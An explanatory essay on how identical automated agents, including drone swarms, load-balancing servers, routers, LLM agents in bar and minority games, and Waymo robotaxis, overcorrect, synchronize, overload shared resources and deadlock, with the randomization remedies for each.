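The outdoor performance of drone swarms is still highly sensitive to how designers set interaction strengths and manage delays, according to *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025). In the flight tests of *Decentralised, Self-Organising Drone Swarms using Coupled Oscillators* (2025), five drones took off in a cross, and the outer four kept moving towards the centre and back. Smoothing the signals helped, which suggests that noise was at least part of the cause. But smoothing can also add delay, because it averages the latest reading with older ones.

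In *FDA Flocking*, Jond and Saska (2026) had each of ten simulated drones predict its neighbours' velocities a second ahead from their current acceleration. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and noisy sensors, these drones flew almost as well as under perfect conditions, while drones that only reacted did not reliably line up. The test changed delay and noise together, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from countering the delay. Predicting too far ahead can also destabilise the flock, because prediction errors grow the further ahead the drones predict.

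Delay reduces order in the tank, but it can also increase it. According to *Feedback control and delayed interactions in active matter* (2026), a review of groups of self-propelled particles, short delays can make a group more orderly, while long ones break it up. Much of the recent theory concerns "swarmalators", simulated agents whose movement and rhythm affect each other. Tchinda Djeudjo, Sar and Carletti (2026), in *The role of asymmetric time delay and its structure in 1D swarmalators*, show that the group's behaviour depends on which part of the rule uses old information and how old that information is. *Time delay in the 1d swarmalator model* (2026) identifies a family of unsteady states that do not occur without delay. Identical robots with a delay could fluctuate in the same way, so an engineer who sees a real swarm fluctuate can't assume that noise or differences between the robots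 are the cause.

### Choosing servers from old figures

Software systems also act on late information. Large computing services spread incoming tasks over many servers, and an obvious policy is to send each task to the server with the shortest queue. But sharing up-to-the-second queue lengths takes a lot of resources. The engineer Brooker (2012) describes the temptation to work from a saved copy that refreshes now and then, and *Balanced allocation* (2026) points out that a system balancing work across the globe can't have perfect information about every server.

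Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, studied what happens when tasks choose servers using out-of-date queue lengths. In his main simulations, 100 servers ran at 90% of capacity, and a bulletin board showed the length of every queue but was updated only at fixed intervals. Joining the shortest queue works very well when the board is current, but it did worse than choosing a server at random when the board was even slightly out of date.

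Suppose the board lists ten servers as idle. In the time a server needs for one task, about 90 new tasks arrive and all go to those ten servers, which can finish only about ten of them. Meanwhile the other 90 servers work through their queues. At the next refresh, the ten are the busiest and a few others look idle, so new tasks go to those instead. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to shoppers rushing to a newly opened checkout. The builders of a real system called TranSend had seen their queues oscillate rapidly for the same reason. Coding agents that all pick whichever machine a status page lists as free could well do the same.

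A much better policy is for each task to look up two servers at random and join the one with the shorter listed queue. Over a wide range of refresh intervals, this beat looking up three servers or reading the whole board. A server that looks idle attracts only the tasks that happen to draw it, so the tasks don't all go to a few servers.

Varying the age of the information also reduced herding. When every task used queue information exactly *T* seconds old, herding was about as bad as with the periodic board. When the ages varied at random around the same average, all the policies improved, and wider variation helped more. Tasks that arrived together no longer used the same information, and some used information that was nearly current.

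TranSend's engineers solved their problem by adding each task to the board as soon as it had chosen a server, without waiting for the server to report. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, this did substantially better than looking up two servers when there were many servers and refreshes were rare. It counters overcorrection because each new task can take into account earlier choices that the servers' reports don't yet reflect. This requires a central record that every task can read and update.

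### Messages that fall into step

Machines can also begin to act at the same moment without reading the same figure. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) investigated this in routers, the devices that direct traffic between computer networks. Routers of the time sent one another updates at regular intervals. In 1988, Floyd and Jacobson saw all the routers on their laboratory's network begin sending updates at the same time within hours of a restart, although each one ran on its own two-minute timer. Engineers had assumed that routers started at different times would keep sending at different times.

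The cause was a small detail in the routers' common policy. A router restarted its timer only after sending its own update and processing any that arrived in the meantime. Suppose router B's message arrives while router A is preparing its own. A processes B's message before restarting its timer, and B does the same with A's, so they restart their timers together and send together the next time. Because each now has two messages to handle per round, the pair takes slightly longer than a lone router, and its sending time slips later until it coincides with a third router's. The cluster of three slips even faster and picks up more routers.

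Small random variations in timing break clusters up again, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The change from one outcome to the other is abrupt. Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router can switch a network from sending messages entirely out of step to sending them all at once. As with the sixteenth pump, the added router is no different from the others.

There is less evidence that synchronization causes harm than there is for the mechanism behind it. In 1992, messages from Berkeley to MIT were lost every 90 seconds because routers along the way stopped forwarding traffic while they processed updates, but nobody could show that the routers were synchronized. The link is clearer in Sprite, an early networked operating system. Its computers fell into step while waiting for a failed file server to return, and their simultaneous attempts to recover caused a substantial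 delay. Synchronized agents are also more likely to overcorrect, because they all act on the same reading before any of them can see what the others have done.

### What the remedies cost

Lowering the gain is the most direct way to prevent overcorrection, but it slows the response. If the designer cuts each pump's strength from 0.1 to 0.02, sixteen pumps settle without overshooting, but a single pump then takes about 34 seconds to halve the gap instead of six. A setting that is safe for the full fleet therefore makes a small one respond slowly, unless the agents know how many of them are active and adjust. Where the response prevents collisions, as with the drones, lowering the gain can also make the fleet less safe.

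Checking only a few options works by ignoring most of the information, which is wasteful when the information is fresh. When it is old enough, checking even two options is worse than choosing at random. The best number to check depends on the information's age, which an agent may not know. The method also needs many interchangeable options. A tank has only one water level, so the nearest equivalent is to let a few randomly chosen pumps act on each reading, which slows the response just as lower gain does.

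Keeping routers out of step takes more random variation in their timers than an engineer might expect. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that routers that took 0.3 seconds to process an update would have to vary their timers by at least a second. The *Jitter* section of RFC 1771, an internet routing standard, calls for routers to multiply certain timers by a random factor of at least 0.75. A router that shortens an interval by a quarter sends up to a third more messages.

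Randomness can also reduce the pumps' swings, but only if it gives some pumps fresher readings. Suppose the ages of the readings in a large fleet vary around an average of one second, with many nearly fresh and a few very old (an exponential distribution). The average reading *y* then follows the true gap *x* according to dy/dt = (x − y)/τ, and the pumps act on that average, so dx/dt = −N k y. These equations also describe a spring with friction, so the swings fade however many pumps there are. If the fleet has the combined strength of sixteen pumps, each swing is about 7% of the size of the last, whereas a fixed one-second delay would make each swing 5% larger than the last.

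But if the gauge itself is a second late, every pump's reading is at least a second old, and a random wait only makes it older. Adding random waits that average one second lowers the largest stable number of pumps from fifteen to eleven.

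## Identical agents competing for limited capacity

Agents can share some resources only if they do different things. When ten robotaxis need charging and the depot has six chargers, four of them must wait. If all ten run the same policy and see the same information, nothing determines which four wait. The pumps and servers overcorrected because their readings were out of date, but fresher readings would not help here.

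### The El Farol bar problem

The best-known version comes from economics. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar modeled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They can't ask each other's plans and know only how many people came in past weeks.

A forecast of how busy the bar will be turns out wrong if everyone shares it. When everyone expects a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, but when they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

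Arthur simulated people who forecast in different ways. He wrote several dozen simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a random handful. Each week, everyone acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, though the weekly numbers kept fluctuating. About 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing.

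Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. Exact copies all have the same record of past attendance, so they all find the same rule most accurate, and attendance is either 0 or 100 every week. Better rules don't help if everyone switches to them together.

### A hundred copies and sixty places

Suppose 100 copies of one policy share a resource with room for 60, and each copy uses the resource if fewer than 60 used it last time. If 35 used it last time, all 100 use it now. In the next round none of them use it, then all 100 do again, and the cycle repeats forever. Average use is 50, which would look fine in a monthly report, but the resource is overloaded half the time and unused the other half.

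If every copy instead ignores the past and goes with probability 0.5, average attendance is still 50, but the standard deviation is only 5 and attendance exceeds 60 in about 2% of rounds. Copies of one policy can therefore share a resource safely if the policy is random in the right way.

The probability has to be right, because demand that averages exactly 60 will exceed 60 almost half the time:

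| Probability of going | Average attendance | Rounds with more than 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 55 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 46% |

The safest of these settings leaves ten places empty in an average round. A bigger fleet wastes a smaller share of its places, since random deviations grow only with the square root of the number of agents. With 10,000 agents and 6,000 places, a probability of 0.59 also gives an overload in about 2% of rounds but leaves fewer than 2% of places empty on average.

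The copies also have to toss separate coins. If they all start their random-number generators from the same seed, they all go or all stay at home. Partial dependence does damage too. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of attendance when *N* agents each go with probability *p* and the choices of any two have correlation ρ:

variance = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

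For 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by almost 11. If attendance still roughly follows a bell curve, the fleet with *p* = 0.5 has an overload in about a quarter of rounds instead of 2%. Adding agents and places in proportion no longer helps much, because the agents' shared deviations don't average out.

An operator can program its own fleet to toss the coin. Self-interested agents have a reason to abandon the coin toss, because an agent that knew the other 99 were tossing fair coins would do best by always going.

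### The minority game

Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. Each round, an odd number of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The agents see only which side won in each of the last *m* rounds. A strategy assigns one choice to every possible history of that length. Each agent holds a few random strategies and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

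The usual measure of how well the group does is the volatility, σ²/N, where *N* is the number of agents. Moro's introductory guide, *The Minority Game*, counts each agent as +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The sum is the difference in size between the two sides, and σ² is the variance of that difference over time. If each agent independently tosses a fair coin, the volatility is exactly 1. If all the agents always move together and each side is equally common, it is *N*, and if they always split as evenly as an odd number allows, it is 1/N. The 100 copies that alternated between going and staying at home therefore score 100, compared with 1 for the coin-tossers.

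When each agent chooses both sides equally often, the formula for correlated agents gives

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

so the volatility measures how alike the agents act.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the game with 101 agents, each with two strategies. When the agents remembered only a few rounds, volatility was much higher than if they had chosen at random. As their memory grew, volatility fell below the random level, reached its minimum at six rounds, and then slowly rose back towards that level. Moro explains that for a given number of strategies per agent, the volatility per agent, σ²/N, depends only on the ratio 2^m/N, where m is the number of rounds remembered and N is the number of agents. It is lowest when this ratio is about 0.5.

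With a memory of two rounds, only 16 different strategies exist, so many agents respond alike. Savit and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, which can begin when the left side wins after a certain history. Every strategy that recommends left after that history gains a point. When the history comes up again, an agent goes right only if both its strategies recommend it, which is true of about a quarter of the agents. The other three quarters go left and lose. The strategies that recommend right then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the cycle can restart. The agents' own scoring creates this feedback loop by driving most of them towards the side that won the last time the same history occurred.

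Challet and Zhang also tested a process similar to the way fleets form, replacing the worst player at intervals with a copy of the best one. Fluctuations shrank over time when the copying sometimes changed a strategy, but perfect copying eventually left only clones of one successful player, and the result was "tremendous waste". The clones could still differ a little because each started its scores from zero.

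### Do language models toss the coin?

A language model that understands the bar problem could in principle work out that it should randomise. Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language-model agents decide whether to go to a bar with room for one or two. Their 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds each and covered 154 agents. The small models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent received the number of players, the capacity, and the attendance over the last five to ten rounds. It gained a point for going when there was room or staying at home when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

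With four agents and two places, the large models had an overload in 72.5% of rounds and the small ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with a policy in which each agent goes with probability *C*/*N*, where *C* is the capacity and *N* is the number of agents. Here that probability is 1/2, which gives an overload in 31.25% of rounds.

They then sorted the agents into three groups by behaviour. The largest, with 48% of the agents, went in 85% of rounds and seldom found room. A second group, with a quarter of the agents, went in only 20% of rounds, and its average member had a streak of 73.5 rounds without getting a place. The rest went in 59% of rounds and did best. No group came close to the calibrated coin, even after 100 rounds of feedback. A few agents may have done so, because sorting them into exactly three groups would not have shown a handful of exceptions.

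Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents failed because they reasoned alike and so acted in step. Their own figures point to a simpler cause. In three-agent runs with one place, all the agents shared a personality prompt:

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

The diversity measure reported for these runs implies that the typical correlation between two agents was only about 0.06 to 0.14. The optimists went to the bar too often, and synchrony probably added little to the overload. Even three independent agents that each go 80% of the time would overload the bar in 90% of rounds.

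The comparison between large and small models deserves little weight. As Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in personalities and in the method of adding randomness. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in the group that did best, whose members took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average. But with two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in one in at least 54% of rounds. Both figures can be right only if they come from different runs.

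*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of copies themselves. It varied the number of copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro playing alongside the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in an 11-agent minority game. To illustrate the paper's theory with made-up numbers, suppose weak agents choose the left side 60% of the time, and strong agents respond by choosing the right 80% of the time. On average, each weak agent then adds a net 0.2 to the left, and each strong agent adds a net 0.6 to the right. The right stays less crowded only while strong agents make up less than a quarter of the population. Above that share, they crowd one another out unless some of them randomise.

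In the pilot, a single copy of the stronger model had a small and noisy advantage, two or three copies had none, and six copies did worse than the weaker model. The same reversal appeared in a control where the strong agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd, so acting alike was enough to cause it. Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number that it could use in any way. Few choices followed the number, and the advantage did not return.

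Random sampling inside the model is a less reliable way to make identical agents choose differently than a coin flip. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to pick different targets without exchanging messages. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, they completed no episodes. At a higher temperature, they picked different targets on some steps but still collided on others.

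### How scarce the resource is

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied the capacity from one place to six for seven agents. The agents ran on six small models, with two agents using GPT-2. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters and were far smaller and older than those behind current agents. Johnson chose them because they could run on a car or a medical device without an internet connection. Each setting had 20 runs of 500 rounds.

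The language model's part in each decision was narrow. It read the attendance in the last ten rounds as a string of digits and predicted the next one. Ordinary code outside the model, which held the capacity, then added up the probabilities of all the digits that meant there would be room. If this sum is *q*, and the agent's disposition is *d*, then

chance of going = d q + (1 − d)(1 − q)

An agent with *d* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite. In the more advanced versions, the agents adjusted their dispositions by trial and error, and in the most advanced they also formed factions with agents of similar disposition.

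The outcome depended on the ratio of capacity (C) to population (N). Below a ratio of about 0.5, identical agents that went with probability C/N had the lowest overload, and identical agents that learned had the highest. Above about 0.6, the different models that learned had almost no overloads. The results crossed near 0.5, as they did with 11 and 15 agents. With a single place for seven agents, the version with factions had an overload in 91.5% of rounds.

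Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars should use identical cheap software if it has two charging stations, and different models that learn if it has five. But neither of the identical fleets ran on a language model. Johnson calculated their results, and in the better fleet each car decides at random with the same fixed probability. The experiment therefore supports random choice with a calibrated probability when stations are scarce, but not the use of seven copies of a cheap model.

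The crossover itself may have little to do with intelligence. In the main runs, the dispositions started evenly spread from 0 to 1, so they averaged 0.5, and the formula then gives an average chance of going of about 0.5 whatever the models predict. Johnson reports that in the version with factions, three or four of the seven agents still went on average when there was room for more. Seven agents that toss fair coins would behave similarly:

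| Places for seven agents | Overload if each goes with probability C/7 | Overload if each tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four places, at a ratio of about 0.5. The fair coin has few overloads when places are plentiful because it leaves many of them empty. Demand that stays near half the fleet while capacity changes can also explain much of Johnson's result.

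### A reserve that regrows

In the bar problem, a crowded night does no lasting damage. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a resource that agents can use up. In each run, four copies of one model each managed a household's electricity and shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The 180 runs used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Of the three main experiments with language models, this one comes closest to a fleet.

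Every household ran 2.75 kWh short per round, or 11 kWh for all four. It could request energy from the reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buy expensive power from the grid. The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started half full and refilled each day by

inflow = r S (1 − S/K)

where *S* is the energy stored, *K* is the capacity and *r* sets the speed. Inflow is greatest when the reserve is half full. In the scarcest main setting it peaks at 9.17 kWh, but with only 15 kWh left it drops to about 6.9. If the agents take more than flows in, the next inflow is smaller, and the same requests then drain the reserve faster. Heavy use also reduces its capacity.

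The team changed only *r* between the main settings and measured how far, on average, the reserve ended each night below the half-full level. A gap of 0 means it never ended a night below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty:

| Peak inflow (shortfall 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
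| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the scarcest of these settings, the reserve was effectively empty at the end of at least one night in 29 of 30 runs. Households bought more than 90% of their grid power in the second half of the run. Over the first 12 rounds, requests across the three models averaged about 11 kWh, or 1.21 times the peak inflow. This suggests that, on average, the agents kept requesting their ordinary shortfall while the reserve ran down.

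The households could have avoided this if each had cut its use by only about half a kilowatt-hour a night, which would have roughly matched requests to the peak inflow. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

This calculation makes it less certain that the failure is collective. The same calculation would apply to a household with its own reserve a quarter the size, and a short-sighted agent might drain that reserve too. The team did not test a single agent this way. They acknowledge that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate could all have produced the same pattern.

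### Policy, prompt or missing information

The range from 25% to 89% across Mori and Johnson's personalities suggests that a prompt can determine the outcome almost by itself. Some prompts even make overload the sensible result. The bar game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) pays 10 for going when there is room, 1 for staying at home and −2 for going when the bar is too full, and its prompt describes going as usually the better choice. With these payoffs, an agent does better on average by going unless the chance that the bar will be too full is above 75%, so agents that overfill it on most nights may be doing what their instructions reward.

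Prompts can also encourage cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that shared network capacity tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and did not frame the game as zero-sum. The prompt can't fully explain what happened in the energy experiment, since the same wording did no harm when the reserve refilled quickly.

Missing information matters most in Johnson's experiment. His agents were not told the capacity or the number of agents, so they could not have calculated C/N. The coin he compared them with used both numbers. Mori and Johnson's agents had both numbers and still went too often. The energy agents did not see one another's requests or know how long the run would last, but their prompt included the number of households and the expected inflow. An agent could have divided 9.17 kWh by four to get a fair share of 2.29 kWh,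 then compared that with its own shortfall of 2.75 kWh.

Some of the failure therefore lies in the policy, meaning how the model uses the information it has. Three of Mori and Johnson's agents went in every round and never got a place. They lost a point each time, and staying at home would have been no worse. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's gap in the scarcest of the main energy settings fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but the other two models did not improve.

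Newer models may also handle some of these games well. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games after they were told that the other players were copies of themselves. When two copies had to choose different actions, several open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) did much worse than the standard game-theoretic solution, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat it. The team did not test those two in larger groups because of the cost. In congestion games with four to six agents and two options, most of the open-weight models again did worse than the standard solution, but two clearly beat it.

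### From games to deployed fleets

The overload rates in these experiments are not forecasts for real charging networks or computing clusters. The language models' bar and minority games mostly had between three and 15 agents, and Mori and Johnson's runs lasted at most 100 rounds. Agents mostly had two options and couldn't exchange messages, reserve a place or join a queue. Communication alone might not prevent overload. Mori and Johnson report that the 20 agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) could talk to one another, and attendance still hovered slightly above capacity. A booking system would prevent it, because it turns agents away once every place is taken, however they reason.

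The coin-toss arithmetic does apply to larger fleets, since it depends only on the number of agents, their probability of going and the correlation between them. An operator can measure all three without knowing how the model reasons. The operator also doesn't have to rely on the model to randomise. Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model choose the probability and having separate code toss the coin.

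Somebody still has to keep each agent's probability of attending up to date. If the fleet grows from 100 to 120 agents, each still attending with probability 0.5, while the capacity stays at 60, average attendance rises from 50 to 60, and the share of rounds with an overload rises from 2% to 46%.

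## Robotaxis that block and set off one another

Drivers can't book a narrow street or a car park entrance the way they can book a depot's chargers, so they have to settle who goes first when they meet. Engineers design a robotaxi's software mainly for encounters with human drivers, but as a fleet grows, more and more of the other cars run the same software.

### The honking depot

In the summer of 2024, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, waited and recharged between trips in a car park at 2nd and Harrison streets in San Francisco. Cars there began honking at night on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. There were over three dozen of them, according to Lu's *Are AIs talking to each other by honking at 4 a.m.?*.

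The noise came from a safety feature Waymo had introduced that January, which makes a car honk when another vehicle reverses too close to it. ABC30's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) gives the everyday example of honking at someone who is slowly backing out of a parking space and hasn't seen you. In a statement included in Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty*, Waymo said the feature worked well in the city but the company hadn't expected so much honking in its own car parks.

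Honking is probably useless between two Waymos. A horn is meant to alert a driver who hasn't looked, but a reversing Waymo has sensors facing every direction and has presumably already detected the car behind it.

In Waymo's explanation, a reversing car triggered the honking, although many reports described the cars as honking at one another, which suggests that one horn set off the next. The simplest reading of the first two weeks is therefore that car A reversed into a space, car B honked, and A carried on parking. This is an interaction between copies, since a car alone in the car park would have stayed silent, but it is not yet a feedback loop, because B's honk did not change what A did next.

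Waymo announced a software update on Tuesday 13 August, but the honking resumed that night in a different place. In The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, Sophia Tung, a software engineer who was streaming the car park live on YouTube, said that several cars missed the entrance, drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building, got stuck in a queue there and started honking. Waymo said that its repair had stopped the honking in the car park but led to the jam in the street, according to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024). The update may not have been the whole cause, because a resident had apparently filmed six cars stuck in an adjoining street the week before. Waymo installed a second update on the Wednesday and, Tung said, also closed the cul-de-sac to its cars.

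After a couple of quiet days, enough cars came back at once to form a queue outside the car park. One of them reversed towards the cars waiting behind it. The next car honked and backed up too, which brought it closer to the car behind, and that car did the same. The Verge called this a chain reaction, and the term is exact because each car repeated the action that had set it off, as each driver in a phantom jam repeats the braking of the car in front. Each reversing car caused about one more to reverse, so the gain was about 1.

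Each car that reversed caused another to reverse, and the honking was a by-product. An update that only silenced the horns would end the noise but leave the cars backing into one another's space. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director, apologised on Tung's livestream on 19 August, and Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that all the cars had received a fix by then. It does not specify whether the fix changed how the cars queue. Nobody has explained why the cars backed up. Perhaps each was making room for the one in front, as a considerate driver would.

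Waymo also said it would love to have a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles, according to ABC7 News. This suggests that in 2024 Waymo's driving policy treated another Waymo much like any other car.

### How encounters grow with the fleet

A fleet of *N* cars contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, because each car can meet *N* − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Two cars make one pair, six make 15, and 36, roughly the number in the depot, make 630. Doubling the number of cars to 72 would make 2,556 pairs, about four times as many.

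The formula counts possible encounters, most of which never happen. Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in August 2026, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). That makes almost eight million pairs, but a car in Phoenix will not meet one in San Francisco. The formula is more useful within a fixed area. If a company doubles the number of cars on the same streets and changes nothing else, each car meets copies of itself about twice as often, and the total number of meetings roughly quadruples.

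Suppose that one meeting in 100,000 between copies goes wrong. A fleet with 1,000 such meetings a day has a problem about every 100 days. With twice as many cars, it has about 4,000 meetings a day and a problem about every 25 days. An error that each car makes by itself would only double in frequency. An operator could look for this difference in its records, although bigger fleets tend to come with heavier traffic of every kind, which would blur the comparison.

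The same arithmetic helps explain why the horn problem did not show up in city driving. If robotaxis make up 1% of traffic, about one in a hundred cars a robotaxi meets in the city is another robotaxi, while in the depot nearly all of them are.

### The dead-end street of December 2025

On Saturday 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco and kept residents from driving out. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports Waymo's explanation that two of the cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. Neither car had passengers. A third Waymo came down the hill and, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), appeared to stop when it sensed the other two.

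A video of the scene drew millions of views but shows only the aftermath of the contact. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a later clip, in which a worker in a safety vest opens the driver's door of the car that stood across the road. That car then backs up by itself, and the first one drives uphill. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes Waymo as saying its roadside team manually drove the vehicles back to the depot.

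The order in which the cars got free suggests that they were not all waiting for one another, although people called it a standoff. The car facing uphill could not leave until the one across the road moved, and that car stayed put until the worker arrived. It may have been following a rule to stop after any contact, in which case it would also have stopped after touching a delivery van. If so, the copies made things worse mainly because none of them cleared the road unaided, whereas a person in any of the three cars might have backed up a few metres.

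Similar blockages can happen without contact. The following Tuesday, one Waymo had trouble getting into a garage in the South of Market district, and several Waymos held up traffic in both directions, KTVU reports. Residents there said this happened regularly.

### Fifty empty cars in Atlanta

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive in northwest Atlanta complained that empty Waymos kept driving into their cul-de-sac, turning round and leaving. The cars had first appeared about two months earlier and had started coming in large groups in the previous couple of weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026). One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven one morning. Another resident put a child-shaped warning sign in the road, which blocked the turning circle, and at one point eight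 Waymos were stuck trying to turn round.

The visits came from a routing fault. They look like one error repeated across the fleet, since a single Waymo with the same fault could have made the same pointless trip. But this is uncertain, because FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that Waymo did not specify the fault. The company positions waiting cars near busy areas. If its system moves cars on when an area already has enough of them, the cars already waiting there may have helped cause it to send others to Battleview Drive.

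The cars jammed because each needed space to turn, and the cars behind it occupied that space. A car that met the sign alone could have backed out. At 50 cars an hour, one arrives every 72 seconds, so if none can leave, eight collect in about ten minutes.

Waymo said it had addressed the routing with its fleet partner. The change keeps cars off Battleview Drive but doesn't help eight cars that end up in another dead end. Closing the cul-de-sac in San Francisco two years earlier had the same limitation.

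### Deadlock and symmetry

In a *deadlock*, each agent waits for another, so none moves. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the cars in these incidents were ever deadlocked, because the public evidence is mostly residents' videos and company statements a sentence or two long. An investigator would need the cars' logs to see what each car detected and what it was waiting for. Theory can still show when identical agents are at risk of deadlock.

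Take two cars with the same policy π that meet head-on in a street with room for one. Suppose the scene is perfectly symmetrical, so that each car observes of the other exactly what the other observes of it. Then

π(observation_A) = π(observation_B)

and both cars make the same move. If π is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action for the same observation, the next scene is symmetrical too, and so is every scene after that. If the policy is to yield, both cars wait forever. If it is to edge forward and retreat when blocked, they advance and retreat together, which computer scientists call a *livelock*. Two people who keep stepping to the same side of a corridor are in a brief one.

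*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a driver who was following two Waymos through a San Francisco tunnel in September 2025 and saw them zigzag, changing lanes at the same moment. One sighting proves little, but two cars reacting in the same way would look like this from outside.

Real streets are rarely symmetrical, and identical robotaxis often get past each other. Newser has a February 2023 photograph of two Waymos that stopped face to face in San Francisco and then drove on. One car may have arrived slightly earlier or had more room beside it. Such a difference helps only if both cars use it to reach the same decision about which goes first. If they arrive at the same instant and each independently estimates from its own noisy sensors which was first, their estimates will conflict half the time, and both will wait or both will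 go.

Yielding to a human driver usually works because the other driver takes the offered gap, though sometimes too eagerly. *Report 30270-13451*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a Waymo that stopped on a narrow street in December 2025 to yield to an oncoming pickup truck. The truck kept coming and the two collided, with no reported injuries, but they did not get stuck waiting for each other.

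A sensible priority rule can fail when the situation is too symmetrical. At a four-way stop, drivers who arrive together yield to the car on their right. If there are cars on three of the four roads, one has nobody on its right and goes first, but if there are cars on all four, each has a car on its right and the rule tells every driver to wait.

### The dining philosophers

Computer scientists study this with a puzzle about philosophers at a round table. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose all of them follow the rule "pick up the left fork, then the right, and hold on to what you have". If they all pick up their left forks at once, each holds one fork and waits forever for the other.

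Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981) that no cleverer rule of this kind can prevent deadlock. The result applies when the philosophers all follow the same deterministic rule, start in the same state and have no outside coordinator. Suppose they act in turn around the table, taking one small step each per round. In the first round they all do the same thing. If it involves a fork, they all reach to the same side, so each deals with a different fork and finds it in the same condition. They therefore end the round in identical states, and the same holds for every later round. If one philosopher ever ate, all of them would be eating at the end of that round, which is impossible because neighbours share a fork.

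The proof relies on the worst possible timing, so it shows only that the identical philosophers' rule can't by itself guarantee that they eat. With ordinary, uneven timing, they may eat for years.

In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to take first, waits for that fork, then checks the other. If the other is taken, the philosopher puts the first fork back and tosses again. All the philosophers still follow the same rule, but their separate coin tosses eventually lead them to act differently, and with probability 1 somebody eats.

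The puzzle can also be solved without randomness. A waiter can keep at least one philosopher from reaching for forks at any given time. Or one philosopher can take the right fork first while everyone else starts with the left, so that they can't all end up waiting for one another in a circle.

### Breaking the tie on a road

A stretch of road is like a fork in the dining philosophers problem, since a car occupies one stretch while it waits for the next. But the stretch is harder to give up than a fork, because the car has to reverse, and it can't if another car has pulled up behind.

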